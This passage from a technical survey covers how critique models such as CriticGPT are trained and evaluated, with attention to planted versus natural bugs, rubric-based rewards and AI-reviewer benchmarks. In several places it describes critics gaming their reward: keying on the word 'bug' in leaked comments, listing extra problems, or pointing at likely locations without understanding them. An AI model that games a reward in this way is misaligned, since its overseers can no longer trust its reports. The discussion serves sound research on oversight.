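After training with PPO, CriticGPT was rather cautious. Its complaints were usually right, but on natural bugs it could be less complete than ChatGPT. McAleese and colleagues attributed the lower completeness to this caution and to CriticGPT's smaller training budget. The contractors also tended to overrate their own critiques, which may have contributed. Their critiques averaged 126 tokens, compared with 310 for the models' critiques of the same programs, so the reward model might have learned to favour short critiques about a single problem. The researchers didn't investigate this possibility.

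To make the critiques more complete, they added a search procedure called Force Sampling Beam Search. CriticGPT's critiques quote a passage of the program and then comment on it. The procedure forces the critic to quote further passages, which makes it look for more to criticise. It generates 28 samples for each program and picks the critique with the highest value of

reward model's score + bonus × number of quoted passages.

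Suppose a critique with two quoted passages has a reward score of 1.0, and one with five has a score of 0.4. With a bonus of 0.1 per passage, the totals are 1.2 and 0.9, so the shorter critique ranks higher. With a bonus of 0.3, they are 1.6 and 1.9, so the longer one does. Changing the bonus therefore changes how thorough the critic is without retraining it. The team tried four settings, and the standard one produced four quoted passages on average.

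A longer critique is more likely to mention any given bug, but also more likely to contain a hallucinated problem or a nitpick. Without the reward model's score, the search would select the longest list of complaints. (Critics can also learn during training that listing more problems raises their reward, which is harder to fix.) With the score, the team could balance missed bugs against false alarms, and they got better results than when they applied the same search to ChatGPT.

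Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique often deleted some of its comments and less often added new ones. Their critiques contained fewer hallucinated problems than CriticGPT's own, though more than those of contractors working without help. For a given level of completeness, contractors working with CriticGPT made fewer spurious complaints than CriticGPT alone at any setting.

McAleese and colleagues didn't know which setting would be best for collecting training data. A later team at OpenAI argued that the answer depends on what the critic is for. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a code reviewer that, unlike CriticGPT, can search a whole project and run its code. They want a comment to be worth more to a programmer than it costs:

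P × value of the fix − cost of checking − (1 − P) × cost of a false alarm,

where P is the probability that the comment is correct. Say a comment takes 5 minutes to check and a false alarm wastes another 10. If the bug would have cost an hour, the comment is worth making when P is above 15 ÷ 70, or 21%. If the bug would have cost only 10 minutes, P has to be above 15 ÷ 20, or 75%. A reviewer should therefore mention a possible disaster even when it is probably wrong, and keep quiet about small things unless it is fairly sure.

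Trębacz and colleagues let their reviewer miss some bugs to reduce false alarms, so that programmers would trust it and keep using it. For automatic checks while training a code-writing model, they instead recommend catching as many errors as possible and tolerating false alarms. By October 2025, the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside OpenAI. Within the company, programmers changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. This is an imperfect measure of accuracy, because a programmer may accept a pointless suggestion or ignore a good one.

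### Getting more out of human critiques

A ranking shows the reward model which critique is better but not why. Some newer work trains generative reward models on written critiques, which give reasons. Such a model reads two answers, writes a critique of both and chooses the better answer. It is a kind of critic, though its task is to compare two answers rather than to find the errors in one.

Developers usually reward these models for choosing the answer that people preferred. Since there are only two choices, a model can often be right for bad reasons. Wang and colleagues found that 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices came with a flawed critique, and 44% of those by one model with 7 billion parameters. They therefore added a reward for making the same main arguments as a human critique. For answers without a human critique, a second model learned to predict this reward as a single number.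 Compared with rewarding the choice alone, the method raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The paper gives the second figure as 64.8%, which is the average of only six of the seven.)

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, turn the human critiques into criteria that a model can apply to other answers. They used 60,000 pairs of answers with a known preference, of which only 12,000 had a human critique. The method works as follows:

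1. A large model, Qwen3.7-Max, converts the human critiques into short lists of points that a good critique should make. A smaller model, the rubric generator, learns to write such a list after reading only the question and the two answers.
2. Another model, the verifier, compares a new critique with the list. It marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect, where "incorrect" means that the critique contradicts the point.
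3. A critique that leads to the wrong choice earns 0. One that leads to the right choice earns 1, plus half of a score for how well it covers the list.

With *m* points matched, *u* missing and *e* incorrect, that score is

2m ÷ (2m + u + 2e).

If a critique matches three points, misses one and contradicts one, it scores 6 ÷ 9 = 0.67, and its total reward is 1.33. If it had said nothing about the point it contradicted, it would have scored 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75, so contradicting a point lowers the score more than omitting it. However, a false claim about something that isn't on the list doesn't lower the score at all. Scoring against reference errors has the same weakness, since it also detects omissions more reliably than fabrications. The critiques did not become noticeably longer than those from other training methods, so there is no obvious sign that the model exploited this weakness.

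The list also helps with groups in which every critique leads to the wrong choice, which would otherwise provide no training signal for GRPO. The model gets back one of its critiques with the list and the verifier's marks, but not the right choice, and writes a new critique. If the new critique leads to the correct choice, it replaces the old one, so the group includes a success for training. As Li and colleagues acknowledge, a correct choice doesn't prove that the reasoning has improved, because a model that simply changes its choice will also be right.

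The rubric generator keeps learning throughout. On pairs with a human critique, it earns reward if its list ranks the model's critiques in the same order as the list based on the human critique. On the other 48,000 pairs, it earns reward if critiques that led to the right choice match its list better than those that led to the wrong one.

| Training method | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 62.91% | 63.10% |
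| Reward for the right choice only | 65.93% | 67.44% |
| Method of Wang and colleagues | 66.25% | 67.21% |
| EnGRICH | 69.22% | 70.32% |

These are average accuracies on seven benchmarks. The gain of about three points depends heavily on extending the criteria to pairs without a human critique. When Li and colleagues rewarded critique quality only on the 12,000 pairs that had a human critique, Gemma's average was 67.36%, no better than when it was rewarded only for the right choice. Qwen's gain was a little over a third as large as before. Stopping the rubric generator's training after it had learned to imitate the human-based lists lowered the averages further, to 66.68% for Gemma and 66.24% for Qwen.

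The critiques improved as well as the choices. With the reward for covering the list, 17% of Gemma's correct choices had a critique that GPT-5.5 judged a poor match for the human one, compared with 26% without it. However, nobody planted errors in these answers, so the human critiques can't be checked against a set of known errors. If annotators consistently overlook a certain kind of error, the lists built from their critiques will probably omit it too.

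## Can models plant the errors instead of people?

Models can plant errors far more cheaply than people can, but somebody or something then has to check their work. A contractor who plants a bug knows that it is a bug. A model may make an edit that changes nothing important, or describe its own edit wrongly. The usual pipeline has five steps:

1. Take an answer that has passed its tests or that experts have checked.
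2. Choose a type of error that could occur in it.
3. Have a model edit the answer to introduce that error.
4. Confirm that the edited answer is wrong, by running tests or asking a model.
5. Store the description of the edit as the reference error.

### From 17,825 correct statements to 52,521 faulty ones

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *FormalRx*, used this pipeline to train a critic that decides whether a mathematical statement in English means the same thing as its translation into Lean, a language in which computers can check proofs.

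The team collected 17,825 correct translations and gave them to Claude Sonnet 4 with a list of 28 error types, such as a missing assumption or a wrong range. For each type that could apply, the model wrote a faulty version and recorded the type, the location and an explanation. One of the statements was Sophie Germain's identity:

a⁴ + 4b⁴ = (a² − 2ab + 2b²)(a² + 2ab + 2b²).

The model removed the brackets around the first factor, so Lean multiplies only 2b² by the second factor. With a = b = 1, both sides of the original equal 5, but the altered right-hand side is 1 − 2 + 2 × 5 = 9. The record lists this as an operator precedence error and quotes the right-hand side as its location.

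| Stage | Examples | Share kept |
|---|---|---|
| Correct translations | 17,825 | |
| Faulty versions written | 70,832 | |
| Faulty versions that compile | 56,673 | 80.0% |
| Faulty versions that pass the label check | 52,521 | 92.7% |

Compiling removes anything that isn't valid Lean, so the critic can't do well just by spotting broken syntax. But the compiler doesn't compare the Lean with the English, and it would accept an edit that left the meaning unchanged. It also rejected many examples for reasons unrelated to the planted error. Most failures came from differences between Lean versions, such as a function name that the newer version no longer accepts.

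Claude Sonnet 4, which makes the edits, also checks the labels under different instructions, though the paper describes the checker as a second model. It compares the original with the altered version and classifies the error again. In one case, an edit had turned "if and only if" into a one-way "implies", and the check changed the label from a general "conclusion error" to a misused logical connective. The check can catch careless labels like this, but it is less likely to catch an edit based on a misunderstanding of Lean, because the same model probably still has that misunderstanding.

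Neither filter proves that an altered translation is wrong, and often no proof could. For example, the one-way version of that statement is still true, and it is wrong as a translation only because it omits part of the English claim. The final decision therefore depends on a model's judgement.

Lean experts rated the planting step correct in 78.3% of 240 judgements and the label check correct in 86.2%. A separate inspection of 200 examples found that 98% had the right label, which is hard to reconcile with the 86.2% figure. If 86.2% applied to the whole dataset, about 7,200 records would be faulty.

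### A critic trained on the result

Wang, Huang and colleagues then trained FormalRx-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, to imitate the records. Its training set contained 42,020 faulty translations and 14,267 correct ones. For each translation, the model gives a verdict, an error type, a location and a corrected version.

| | Verdict right | Location right | Correction right |
|---|---|---|---|
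| Always answering "faulty" (derived) | 74.7% | | |
| Same model before training | 73.9% | 39.8% | 45.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.8% | 73.9% | 71.4% |
| FormalRx-8B | 83.2% | 75.0% | 72.9% |

Training brought a small model level with a much stronger one, and it improved locations and corrections more than verdicts. The comparison favours FormalRx-8B, though, because the test errors came from the same planter as its training errors and the other models saw no examples. On ConsistencyCheck, a collection of natural errors, its verdicts were right 70.2% of the time, compared with 66.8% before training and 84.0% for GPT-5-mini. (Whether planted errors resemble natural ones more generally is a separate question.)

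The critiques did help a translating model repair its failed attempts in a trial on 100 problems. Over three rounds of revision, the share of problems with at least one correct translation rose from 42% to 49% with FormalRx-8B's critiques, and to 44% when a different checker reported only that the translation was wrong. With so few problems, the five-point gap is only weak evidence that the critiques helped more than the other checker's reports.

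### Fixed rules or a prompt?

The oldest way to plant errors is to apply fixed rules, such as changing a constant or swapping an operator. This needs no model and almost no compute. Wang, Huang and colleagues used six such rules to build a second training set from the same correct translations. A critic trained on it caught only 5.3% of the faulty translations in the test, compared with 83.6% for FormalRx-8B. When it reported an error, it was right 96.8% of the time, so it had probably learned to recognise the six edits and little else. But all the test errors came from the model prompted to plant them, and the team doesn't report testing FormalRx-8B on errors made by the rules.

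Rules did better in a test on real bugs. Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-smith*, planted bugs in 128 open-source Python projects. They counted an edit as a bug if it made at least one test fail that had previously passed. They compared four methods:

- Fixed rules changed the structure of a function, for example by removing a loop.
- In a prompted edit, a model saw a function and had instructions to put a bug in it.
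- In a rewrite, a model saw only the function's header and description and wrote the function again, so any bug was accidental.
- In a reversal, a model undid a change that programmers had made to the project in the past.

They then trained a small model to repair bugs from each source and tested it on real bugs.

| Method | Edits that break a test | Cost per edit | Cost per usable bug (derived) | Real bugs fixed after training |
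|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 40.2% | 0¢ | 0¢ | 8.6% |
| Prompted edit | 56.0% | 0.38¢ | 0.7¢ | 5.7% |
| Rewrite | 35.0% | 3.93¢ | 11¢ | 8.8% |
| Reversal | 33.8% | 5.53¢ | 16¢ | 9.2% |

Asking a model for a bug produced the most usable bugs per attempt but the least useful training data. The other three methods are too close to rank, since each result in the last column has a margin of error of about 1.5 to 1.8 points. The models were trained to repair bugs, so the ranking might differ for critics.

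Many edits fail to break a test because no test covers the code they change. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) avoids some of this waste by first mapping which functions each test runs and planting bugs only in those, which produced about 140,000 candidates from 77 projects. However, any pipeline that relies on tests keeps the bugs that existing tests catch and discards the ones they miss, which are those a programmer most needs a critic to find.

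### How prompted models give themselves away

DebugBench is an older collection of bugs that GPT-4 planted in short programs. Szalontai, Verebics and colleagues (2026) found in *Diff-Based Code Corruption Using LLMs for Large-Scale Bugfix Benchmarking* that some of these programs contain text that gives away the bug. One has a variable called `unclosedString` whose value begins "bug introduction", and another has the comment "Here is the bug". A critic trained on such examples could earn reward by searching for the word "bug". Of the 1,414 faulty Python programs, 832 aren't valid Python.

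Szalontai and colleagues also tried smaller open models, which often planted trivial errors or returned the program unchanged. They therefore trained a model to plant errors, using examples from a programming site where people submit solutions until one passes. They paired a wrong solution with a correct one by the same person if the two were at least 70% similar, so each pair showed how a human mistake differs from working code. After filtering, 10,310 pairs remained.

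The planter learned to write a diff, which lists the lines to delete and the lines to insert. Suppose a correct function contains `return total / count`, and the wrong submission has `return total / (count - 1)`. The diff marks the first line with a minus sign and the second with a plus sign, and a program applies the change.

Human mistakes don't come with labels, so a planter trained to imitate them shouldn't learn to write "bug" in a comment. The diff format makes it harder for the planter to return the program unchanged, because every training diff both deletes and inserts something. The team also put all the programs into a standard layout first, so that the planter wouldn't learn to change spacing, and screened out pairs that only rearranged a line, such as a + b becoming b + a. They report that training on complete programs still produced many unchanged copies and that diffs worked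 better, but they give no figures.

Ten attempts to plant an error in each of 3,438 correct programs left 12,629 faulty versions after filtering, or 37% of the attempts. The filters removed duplicates, invalid code, programs that still passed every test and programs that had changed too much. The typical remaining version has three modified lines.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-at-Scale*, applied a similar idea to larger projects. They reversed 13,407 real bug fixes to train a model with 9 billion parameters to turn a fixed file back into the buggy one. A second version of the planter describes the change in words, and another model carries it out. That model's instructions present the change as ordinary editing and never mention a bug, so it can't reveal that it is planting one.

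Training also made the planter less repetitive. Chen and colleagues asked for 200 bugs in each of 50 files. Of the trained planter's usable bugs, 88% were distinct, compared with 62% for a larger model that was only prompted. Variety matters because a critic can memorise a small set of recurring bugs.

### Bugs that spread across a project

Bugs that people plant in code are confined to one place. Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025), in *BugPilot*, got more scattered bugs by having an agent introduce them by accident. They told the agent, which ran Claude Sonnet 4, to invent a new feature for a project and add it without breaking anything. If a test failed afterwards, they kept the result as a bug. For comparison, they told the same agent to plant bugs deliberately.

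| | Deliberate bugs | Accidental bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Files changed, average | 1.3 | 4.2 |
| Length of the change in tokens, average | 435 | 4,376 |
| Share that Claude Sonnet 4 could fix | 54.6% | 41.4% |

The accidental bugs were harder to fix, but they are awkward for training a critic because the agent introduced them unintentionally during a long change, and nobody has a record of where the error is. Sonwane and colleagues had a model write a bug report from the output of the failed tests. That is enough for training a repair agent because the tests can check the repair. But a judge can't use a report that a page no longer loads to check whether a critique has found the cause. Somebody would have to debug the program first to get a proper reference error.

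### Has the critique found the planted error?

With 50,000 planted errors, a program has to decide which critiques found them. FormalRx-8B quotes the code it considers faulty, and the scoring program checks whether the quote exactly matches the recorded location, ignoring spacing. In the test, 4,563 of 7,030 answers matched. Another model judged whether each remaining answer described the same bug as the record, and it accepted 707 more. Experts agreed with this model's judgments 84.6% of the time.

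A critique can also point to the right place for the wrong reason. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) uses match rules that distinguish locating a flaw from explaining it correctly. The benchmark has 1,858 pairs of proposals for machine-learning experiments. One proposal in each pair describes an experiment from a published paper, and the other is a copy in which Claude Opus 4.6 planted a flaw, typically by changing about 2% of the text. The tested model must pick the sounder proposal and explain why.

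A judge model then compares the explanation with a record of what changed and why it is a flaw. Suppose the original experiment tunes its settings on validation data, and the altered one tunes them on the test data, which inflates the final score. The judge has four labels:

| Label | What the explanation must contain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | The same element, the same change and the same reason | "Tuning on the test data inflates the score." |
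| Same element, different reason | The right element, but another complaint about it | "The tuning tries too few settings." |
| Valid but different | Another real flaw | "One random seed is not enough." |
| Not found | No real flaw | "The design is clear and standard." |

The judge may not combine separate remarks into an exact match, and it must choose the second label when the choice between the first two is unclear. These rules stop a vague critique from earning full credit by mentioning everything.

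Ebadian and colleagues used the labels to check whether models were sometimes right by luck. They showed each pair in both orders and took the 8,781 cases in which a model chose correctly in only one order. In those correct choices, 85.5% of the explanations were exact matches and 14.4% named the right element but gave a different reason. If a training reward counted both labels as success, that 14.4% would receive full reward, and a critic could increase its reward by pointing at likely places without understanding them.

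The label an explanation gets depends somewhat on which model judges it. When two other models rechecked 80 explanations that had not been labeled exact matches, one gave the same label in 76 cases and the other in 57.

No explanation received the label "valid but different", probably because the models were comparing two nearly identical texts and focused on the difference. A critic that reads a single answer has no second text to compare, so it will more often find a real error that isn't on record, which is what this label is for.

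The benchmark also shows that selecting for difficulty can favor invalid flaws. Ebadian and colleagues removed many pairs that models found easy, and they estimate from expert reviews that 86% of the remaining flaws are valid. But among the reviewed pairs that all three of the strongest models got wrong, only 66% were valid, compared with 93% where at least two of the models were right. Many of the rejected changes were just reasonable alternatives. A pipeline that keeps only the errors that critics miss will collect edits that aren't errors, and a critic trained on them would learn to object to sound work.

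### Severity levels and clean copies

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) measured false alarms as well as missed errors in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*. They made four copies of each of 30 recent papers in astrophysics and machine learning. One copy had no planted errors, and the other three had up to four each, for a total of 357 across all the papers. The errors involved citations, numbers, mathematics or general matters such as contradictions, and had three levels of severity.

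A subtle numerical error changes a ratio from 0.34 to 0.35 in the abstract but not in the body. In a clear one, a 200-fold speed-up cuts a computation from 13 hours to 6 minutes, when it should be 4 minutes. In a blatant one, 40% of the cases are impossible and "the remaining 75%" are acceptable.

The strongest AI reviewers found 57% to 73% of the subtle errors. Two small models that other teams had trained for reviewing found fewer than 5% of even the blatant ones. An overall detection rate would not show how much of a critic's success comes from errors that any reader would notice. Some of the subtle edits, though, barely count as errors. One deletes the word "Schechter-like" from the description of a model, which leaves the sentence vaguer but still true.

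A program accepted an edit only if the old text occurred exactly once, the new text differed from it, the citation keys stayed the same and the paper still compiled. These checks confirm that the text changed, but not that the change introduced an error.

A clean copy may still contain natural errors, so Zubeldia and colleagues couldn't treat every complaint about one as false. They used models, computer algebra and short programs to sort the complaints into confirmed, false and ambiguous. For most reviewers, under 10% of the complaints were false. Complaints about mathematics were much less reliable. Among the leading systems, 30% of these were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

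Three models from different companies voted on how to match reviews to planted errors, and another pass with the full paper settled doubtful cases. All three models agreed 93.5% of the time. This agreement is stronger evidence of consistency than of accuracy, because models can make the same mistake and a person checked the matches for only one paper.

Both benchmarks only test critics, and Ebadian and colleagues ask others not to train on their data. The methods could still be used for training. The reward could depend on how severe an error is, and clean copies could be used to penalise a critic for inventing problems, much as the correct translations are in the FormalRx data.

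### Cost and yield

SWE-smith produced 50,137 bugs for $1,360 and about 20 hours of one researcher's time, or 2.7¢ and under two seconds of human work per bug. The price includes written descriptions for only 10,000 of the bugs. Describing the rest at 2.54¢ each would bring the total cost to just under 5¢ per bug.

OpenAI hasn't published what CriticGPT's roughly 7,300 planted bugs cost. At the hourly pay of the *Rubrik's Cube* annotators, $1,360 would buy about 55 written code reviews that take fifty minutes each. Even if planting a bug is much quicker than writing a review, $1,360 wouldn't pay for 7,300 bugs.

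Some automated methods use a lot of compute. Chen and colleagues found that BugPilot's method used 2.3 million tokens for each accidental bug, over a hundred times as many as their own trained planter used.

But the contractors also tried to fool a current critic and ranked critiques. Most of the automated pipelines stop once an error breaks a test or passes a label check, without testing it against a critic. Developers can use reinforcement learning, though, to train a model to plant errors that fool a critic.

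## Do planted errors resemble the errors models make?

Researchers faced this question with learned bug detectors years before they did with critique models. These detectors output a warning and a location rather than a written critique, and researchers usually trained them by planting bugs in correct code. The detectors were often more than 90% accurate on further planted bugs, but fewer than 10% of their warnings on real software projects pointed to a real bug. *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev, 2022) traced the drop to a mismatch between the planted bugs and the code that programmers write.

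Planted and natural errors can differ in four ways:

- They can be of different kinds, so that some natural errors never appear among the planted ones.
- The kinds can be the same but occur with different frequencies.
- The share of answers with any error at all (the prevalence) can differ. Half the training answers may be faulty when only one real answer in a hundred is.
- The same error can arise in a different context. Someone planting a wrong sum can put it anywhere, whereas a model gets sums wrong where its arithmetic is weak.

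### How much prevalence alone can do

He and colleagues tested a detector for one kind of bug, the use of the wrong variable, on three sets of Python functions. The detector was nearly perfect on the first set, in which half the functions contained planted bugs like those in its training data. For the second set, they replaced the planted bugs with real ones from the histories of GitHub projects. Recall, the share of bugs that the detector finds, fell by 56 percentage points, but precision, the share of its warnings that are right, fell by only 7. For the third set, they added a large amount of clean code, as in a real project, and precision dropped to 3%.

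The real bugs therefore mostly made the detector miss more, and the clean code made its warnings nearly worthless. The second effect is a matter of arithmetic. If a share π of items has a bug, and a detector catches a share *c* of those and wrongly flags a share *f* of the clean ones, then

precision = π × c ÷ (π × c + (1 − π) × f).

Take a detector that catches 90% of bugs and wrongly flags 10% of clean code:

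| Items with a bug | Correct warnings per 10,000 items | False warnings | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 4,500 | 500 | 90% |
| 1 in 10 | 900 | 900 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 90 | 990 | 8% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 4.5 | about 1,000 | 0.4% |

The detector and the bugs are the same in every row. The last row uses an estimate for real code that He and colleagues cite. To return to 90% precision when one item in a hundred is faulty, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in a thousand clean items.

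The prevalence of errors in a critique model's inputs depends on the actor and the questions. An actor that fails half of a set of olympiad problems gives the critic roughly the same mix of correct and incorrect answers as a balanced training set, but the same actor may get only one routine question in a hundred wrong. This is the easiest of the four differences to fix, because a developer can add more correct answers to the training data.

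### Planted bugs first, then real ones

He and colleagues fixed the prevalence and the bugs together by training in two phases. In the first, the detector saw about 150,000 functions with planted bugs and the same number of clean ones. In the second, it saw a few hundred real bugs among a much larger amount of clean code. For wrong variables, that was 626 bugs and 118,888 clean functions. They compared this with four simpler recipes:

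| Training | Wrong variable: precision | Wrong variable: recall | Wrong operator: precision | Wrong operator: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted bugs only | 3.4% | 35.4% | 9.7% | 49.1% |
| Real bugs only | 0% | 0% | 47.7% | 25.9% |
| Both, mixed together | 5.7% | 24.1% | 13.0% | 41.6% |
| Planted bugs, then planted bugs among mostly clean code | 35.6% | 6.3% | 26.9% | 5.9% |
| Planted bugs, then real bugs among mostly clean code | 64.8% | 13.7% | 52.3% | 44.0% |

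The test for wrong variables had 336 real bugs. The detector trained only on planted bugs gave about 3,470 warnings, of which 119 were right. After both training phases, it gave 71 warnings, of which 46 were right. A programmer could read 71 warnings in an afternoon, but the detector still missed 290 bugs.

The fourth row helps separate the effect of how common bugs are from the effect of what kind they are, because its second phase had the clean code but no real bugs. For wrong variables, the clean code alone raised precision tenfold, and switching to real bugs then roughly doubled both precision and recall. For wrong operators, the real bugs mattered most for recall, which was 44% with them and 6% without.

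Planted bugs were still necessary, because the wrong-variable detector classified every function as bug-free when trained only on real bugs. Training order also mattered, because the planted bugs overwhelmed the real ones when the two were mixed.

He and colleagues then ran the finished detectors on the latest versions of over a thousand other projects and inspected 100 warnings for each kind of bug. Of the wrong-variable warnings, 50 identified real bugs and another 10 identified lesser problems such as unused variables. For a third kind of bug, arguments in the wrong order, 80 of the 100 warnings were false. So the remedy worked much better for some kinds of bug than others, even with real examples of each.

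Each of these detectors was a small network that handled a single kind of bug. Today's language models have learned far more about code, so their recall should fall less on unfamiliar bugs, but the prevalence arithmetic is the same for them.

### Which errors get planted, and how often

A comparison on hardware designs suggests that current models catch planted bugs slightly more often than bugs made by models. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) had twelve language models review code that describes circuits. Each of 42 designs came in a correct version, a version with a bug that a language model had made, and a version with a planted bug, such as a swapped operator. The reviewers missed 28 of 504 model-made bugs (5.6%) and 9 of 504 planted ones (1.8%). Planted bugs may be easier to catch because they change a single visible symbol, while a model's own bug sits in code that the model generated to look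 right.

The reviewers also rejected about 22% of the correct designs, a rate that doesn't depend on how the bugs were made. If one design in ten were faulty, only about a third of the designs they rejected would be faulty. Testing with planted bugs would understate the reviewers' misses threefold, but their false rejections would be the bigger problem for anyone using them.

*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) reports a far larger gap for models that review proposed code changes. Their F1 score, which combines precision and recall into a number from 0 to 1, fell from 0.847 to 0.066 when only real samples counted. The planted bugs were familiar patterns, one per sample, in changes with a median length of five lines. But the models did about fifteen times worse on large changes than on small ones, so the length of real changes may explain much of the drop. The hardware comparison is cleaner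 because it keeps the design the same.

Without guidance, a model may plant errors quite different from those it is meant to imitate. In *Synthetic Students*, MacNeil, Rogalska and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to put bugs into five Java programs and compared these bugs with students' mistakes in 37 million compilations. They collected 125 programs with each of three prompts.

| | Students | No guidance | List of 18 common mistakes | List with frequencies |
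|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs not on the list | – | 68.8% | 6.4% | 9.6% |
| Mismatched brackets | 33.1% | 4.8% | 13.6% | 17.6% |
| Stray semicolon after "if", "for" or "while" | 2.1% | 0.8% | 11.2% | 8.0% |

The list nearly eliminated bugs of the wrong kind, but the frequencies were harder to match. MacNeil and colleagues found no significant difference between the students' mistakes and GPT-4's bugs once the prompt included frequencies, but their reported statistics fit a test that compared only three broad groups (probably syntax, type and other errors). Within those groups, GPT-4 planted about half as many mismatched brackets as it should have, and nearly four times as many stray semicolons.

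To imitate a model's errors in this way, a developer would need a similar tally for that model. Making one would require finding a large sample of the model's natural errors, which is the work that planting was meant to avoid.

### What happened to CriticGPT

McAleese and colleagues compared their planted bugs with natural bugs from ChatGPT's answers. Contractors rated how severe each bug was and how fully a person's review covered the program's serious problems. The planted bugs were more severe, and people's reviews of them were less often complete, so they were also harder to catch.

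That second difference is partly a selection effect, because the comparison included only natural bugs that an earlier rater had already noticed. Some unnoticed bugs may be harder to see than any that a contractor planted.

*PROBE* (2026) illustrates how selective records of fixed bugs can be. It sorted bugs from open-source projects into 33 types and compared those that AI agents reported with those that the projects' maintainers had fixed. Environment-specific bugs made up 10.8% of the maintainers' bugs and 4.7% of the agents' bugs. Bugs that required looking at the program's output, such as a picture, made up 3.8% and 0.7%. The agents more often found logical errors that make a program subtly wrong, and a panel of language models judged 85% of their findings valid. A test set of "natural" bugs that people have fixed would therefore contain relatively few errors of a kind that a critic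 could readily find.

The mismatch affected what CriticGPT learned. Compared with ChatGPT, it did better on planted bugs than on natural ones, and it learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. Training presumably seldom rewarded it for mentioning them, because such comments rarely matched the contractor's record and might count as nitpicks. Besides its general caution, this may be why CriticGPT's critiques of natural bugs could be less complete than ChatGPT's.

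Even so, CriticGPT did better on natural bugs than the ChatGPT model with a similar amount of training, so skill at finding planted bugs must have carried over to some extent. But that model was trained on ordinary ChatGPT data, so the comparison doesn't show how much a critic loses by training on planted bugs instead of natural ones. Measuring that would have required a third critic, trained on as many natural bugs with written descriptions as CriticGPT had planted ones.

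McAleese et al. call planted and real bugs "quite different" and list this among the main limitations of their work. They merged all their critique comparisons into one training set. He et al. got poor results from mixing planted and real bugs and good ones from training on the real bugs last, so a final phase on real bugs might have helped CriticGPT.

### The same error in a different context

Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, found that training on planted errors could fail even when those errors closely matched models' own in kind and frequency.

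They wanted small models to notice and correct mistakes in their own working. The tasks were multiplying four-digit numbers and solving 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles. The models were versions of Qwen2.5-Math, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. The experiment worked as follows:

1. They trained one copy of each model on correct worked solutions only. By reading the mistakes that models made after such training, they worked out which kinds of error to plant.
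2. They wrote a program to plant errors of those kinds. In the sum 9,872 + 86,380 = 96,252, for example, it could add a carry that isn't there and give 106,252.
3. They trained a second copy on solutions of which 20% contained one to four planted errors. After each error came the sentence "Ah! I made a mistake" and then the correct step. The model learned to write the admission and the correction, but training skipped the wrong step so that the model would not learn to make it.
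4. For the test, they cut a solution off just after its first error and let the second copy continue. It recognised the error if it admitted a mistake in the next step, and corrected it if the step after that was right.

The errors in the test came from either the planter or the first copy. The first copy's errors are not strictly the second copy's own, but both copies started from the same model and shared most of their training.

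Wu and colleagues checked the planter on multiplication. They took 100 solutions in which the first copy had made an error and ran the planter 10,000 times at the point of each error. It reproduced the exact wrong step at least once in 95.3% of cases for Qwen, 99.0% for Gemma and 96.0% for Llama. In 70% of Qwen's cases, more than 15% of the planted errors at that point were identical to the model's original error.

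| | Planted errors recognised | Model's own errors recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

Qwen held up best on multiplication, but even there the share of errors it corrected fell from 99% to 40%. The training also did little to improve the final answers. Accuracy rose by less than five points on multiplication, while on Sudoku it rose by about ten points for Qwen and Llama and not at all for Gemma.

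The fall from 94% to 8% on Sudoku is the most striking result, but Wu and colleagues measured coverage only on multiplication, so the Sudoku planter may have missed some kinds of error. Gemma's result on multiplication is stronger evidence that context matters, because the planter reproduced 99% of Gemma's errors and recognition still fell by 63 points.

The likely reason is that the weakness that causes an error also hides it. A model gets a sum wrong because its internal calculation gives the wrong result. If it checks the sum with the same calculation, it gets the same result and misses the error. A planted error is usually in a sum that the model can do, so the wrong figure differs from the model's own answer.

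A hypothetical example shows how this is compatible with near-perfect coverage. Suppose a model mishandles the carry in 5% of additions, and a program plants carry errors in additions at random. With enough attempts, the program will reproduce every carry error that the model makes. But 95% of the planted errors will be in additions the model can do. If the model notices an error only when it can do the addition, it will recognise 95% of the planted errors and none of its own.

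The models' behaviour after admitting a mistake supports this explanation. They often repeated the same wrong step, as Qwen did in a quarter of its failed corrections on multiplication. Making the sampling more random didn't help much, so the model probably still assigned the wrong step the highest probability. Wu and colleagues leave the exact mechanism open, but suggest that a model may learn to compute a step and to check it through separate internal routes, without learning to use the check to change the answer.

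It's unclear how far the result extends. The models were tiny by current standards, and the tasks were toy problems. The models learned by imitating worked examples, not from a reward, and had to flag an error in the step immediately after it. Each model also judged a half-finished solution as if it had written it, so there was no separate critic.

### Does a separate critic escape the problem?

Models correct planted errors much more often when the errors appear to be someone else's, as they do to a separate critic. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) put the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. On grade-school mathematics, fourteen models averaged 88% correct answers when the error appeared to be the user's and 18% when it appeared to be their own. The models could correct most of these errors but rarely did so partway through their own reply.

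Attributing errors to a user helped much less when the errors were natural. Tsui showed each of three models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, its own natural errors as a user's text. The models reached the correct answer in only 4% to 11% of cases. The comparison with planted errors isn't quite fair, because the problems were different and a model's natural errors tend to come from problems it can't solve. A critic might also spot an error without being able to produce the right answer. Still, if the main obstacle were the model's reluctance to contradict itself, attributing the error to a user should have removed it.

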